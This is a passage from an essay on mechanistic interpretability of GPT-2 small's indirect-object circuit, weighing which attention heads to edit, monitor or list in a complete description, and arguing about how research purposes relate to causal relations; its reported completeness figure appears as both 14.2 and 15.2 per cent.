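Someone who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know the total effect of changing a whole set of components, because the rest of the model will adjust to the edit. If she relied on direct effects, she would choose the Name Movers, but deleting all three would reduce the model's lead by only 5 per cent.

The S-Inhibition Heads look like a better target. In the isolated circuit, removing all four left a lead of 0.24, compared with 0.97 after removing the Induction Heads and 1.31 after removing the Previous Token Heads. She would have to repeat the test in the full model, which might compensate more than the isolated circuit could.

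Removing everything that seems relevant is no safer. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the lead fell by 4.75 when they patched all 26 circuit heads with their three-name activity, but by only 3.68 when they patched all 144 heads in the model. This is probably because the remaining heads pushed the model towards the wrong name. Patching only the circuit heads would therefore have overshot the goal of leaving the model with no preference.

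The best place to edit may be a small group of directions in the model's activity rather than a head. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looked for such groups at the second "John" and at the last word. In GPT-2 small, removing the group at the second "John" lowered a measure of how well the model told the names apart to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the group at the last word left it at 0.83. In the five other models, the researchers had to remove both groups when they used the smallest ones that worked. Some researchers argue that edits to directions can work through pathways the model does not normally use, but others dispute this.

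Total effect should also include effects on other tasks. Deleting head 10.7 would raise the right name's lead but make the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. *The Neuroscience Lens* rates the evidence that the circuit is specific to its task as weak. Parts of the circuit's counterpart in GPT-2 medium seem to implement a more general way of copying an item from a list.

### Which components to watch

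A monitor can detect a behaviour by tracking anything that covaries with it, even something that doesn't cause it. Supervenience is therefore the natural relation for monitoring. An engineer could read even the unused copy c to determine whether the example network's output was above 0.5, as long as nobody tampered with the network.

But she should ask for covariation across the conditions in which the monitor will operate. If someone removes the Name Movers, a monitor that watches only them will report that the behaviour has stopped, even though the model still answers "Mary". A monitor that also covers the backups would do better.

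The information also has to be easy to read. Head 10.7 might be a good choice because its attention reveals which earlier word the model is about to repeat. It could therefore warn of copying even though it works against the copying. Nobody seems to have tested it as a monitor. It would respond to many kinds of copying, so someone interested only in indirect objects would also need evidence that the sentence has the right form.

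### Which components to list in a description

Mechanistic constitution, with a stated range of runs, is the best single relation for a complete description. A list of components that covers only intact runs should include the Negative Name Movers and can leave out a component that does nothing until another fails. A list that also covers damaged runs should include the backups. Researchers can then use causal abstraction to identify which step each group carries out, but it is a poor way to decide which components to list, because a simple algorithm leaves out whatever its author did not think to include.

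Although the 26-head circuit is a successful description, Zhang and colleagues found that it reproduced only 14.2 per cent of the model's mistakes on new sentences. They searched for further heads that would reproduce the mistakes, specifying the word position at which each head works. Adding 63 combinations of head and position raised the share to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

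They also traced how some of the mistakes arise. In one sentence, the model answered "Vanessa" instead of the correct name, "Katie". The omitted heads had changed the information stored with the names, so a Name Mover retrieved "Katie" less and a Negative Name Mover retrieved it more. Both changes favoured "Vanessa". The Name Movers alone don't explain this error, and a description limited to components that help would leave out the Negative Name Mover's contribution.

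Supervenience gives a further check on completeness, which the 15.2 per cent figure does not quite provide. Ablating everything outside the circuit changes the inputs to its later heads, so their activity no longer matches the normal run. A stricter experiment would hold all 26 heads at their normal values, alter the rest of the model, and see whether the answer ever changed.

### The case against tying relations to purposes

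A drawback of matching relations to purposes is that role claims can seem to be about the researchers' plans as much as the model, if head 10.7 has a role for someone writing a description but none for someone choosing what to delete. Two teams that disagree about whether a head matters could find that they had different purposes and conclude that they never had anything to dispute.

The purposes also overlap more than the match suggests. An engineer who chooses a monitor by covariation alone may pick something like c, and the monitor will fail when a later edit removes c without changing the behaviour. To avoid this, she needs to know what causes the behaviour. An editor cannot try every set of heads, since even the 26 in the circuit form about 67 million sets, so in practice she needs a description of the mechanism to choose which sets to try.

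One could therefore argue that the single standard should be to find out how the network works and derive everything else from that. This is possible for the example network, whose five equations determine every verdict in its table. It is not yet realistic for GPT-2 small. Researchers have all the weights and can compute the result of any one intervention, but after four years of work on this circuit they are still finding heads that it left out.

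Which relation someone asks about depends on their purpose, but the answer does not, and this weakens the worry about subjectivity. Replacing head 9.9 lowers the lead by 0.294 on those sentences, and copying its activity into a three-name run raises the lead by 2.575, whether the person asking is an editor or an engineer building a monitor. Two teams that state which of these effects they mean can still be wrong about its size, but they can check each other's figures.
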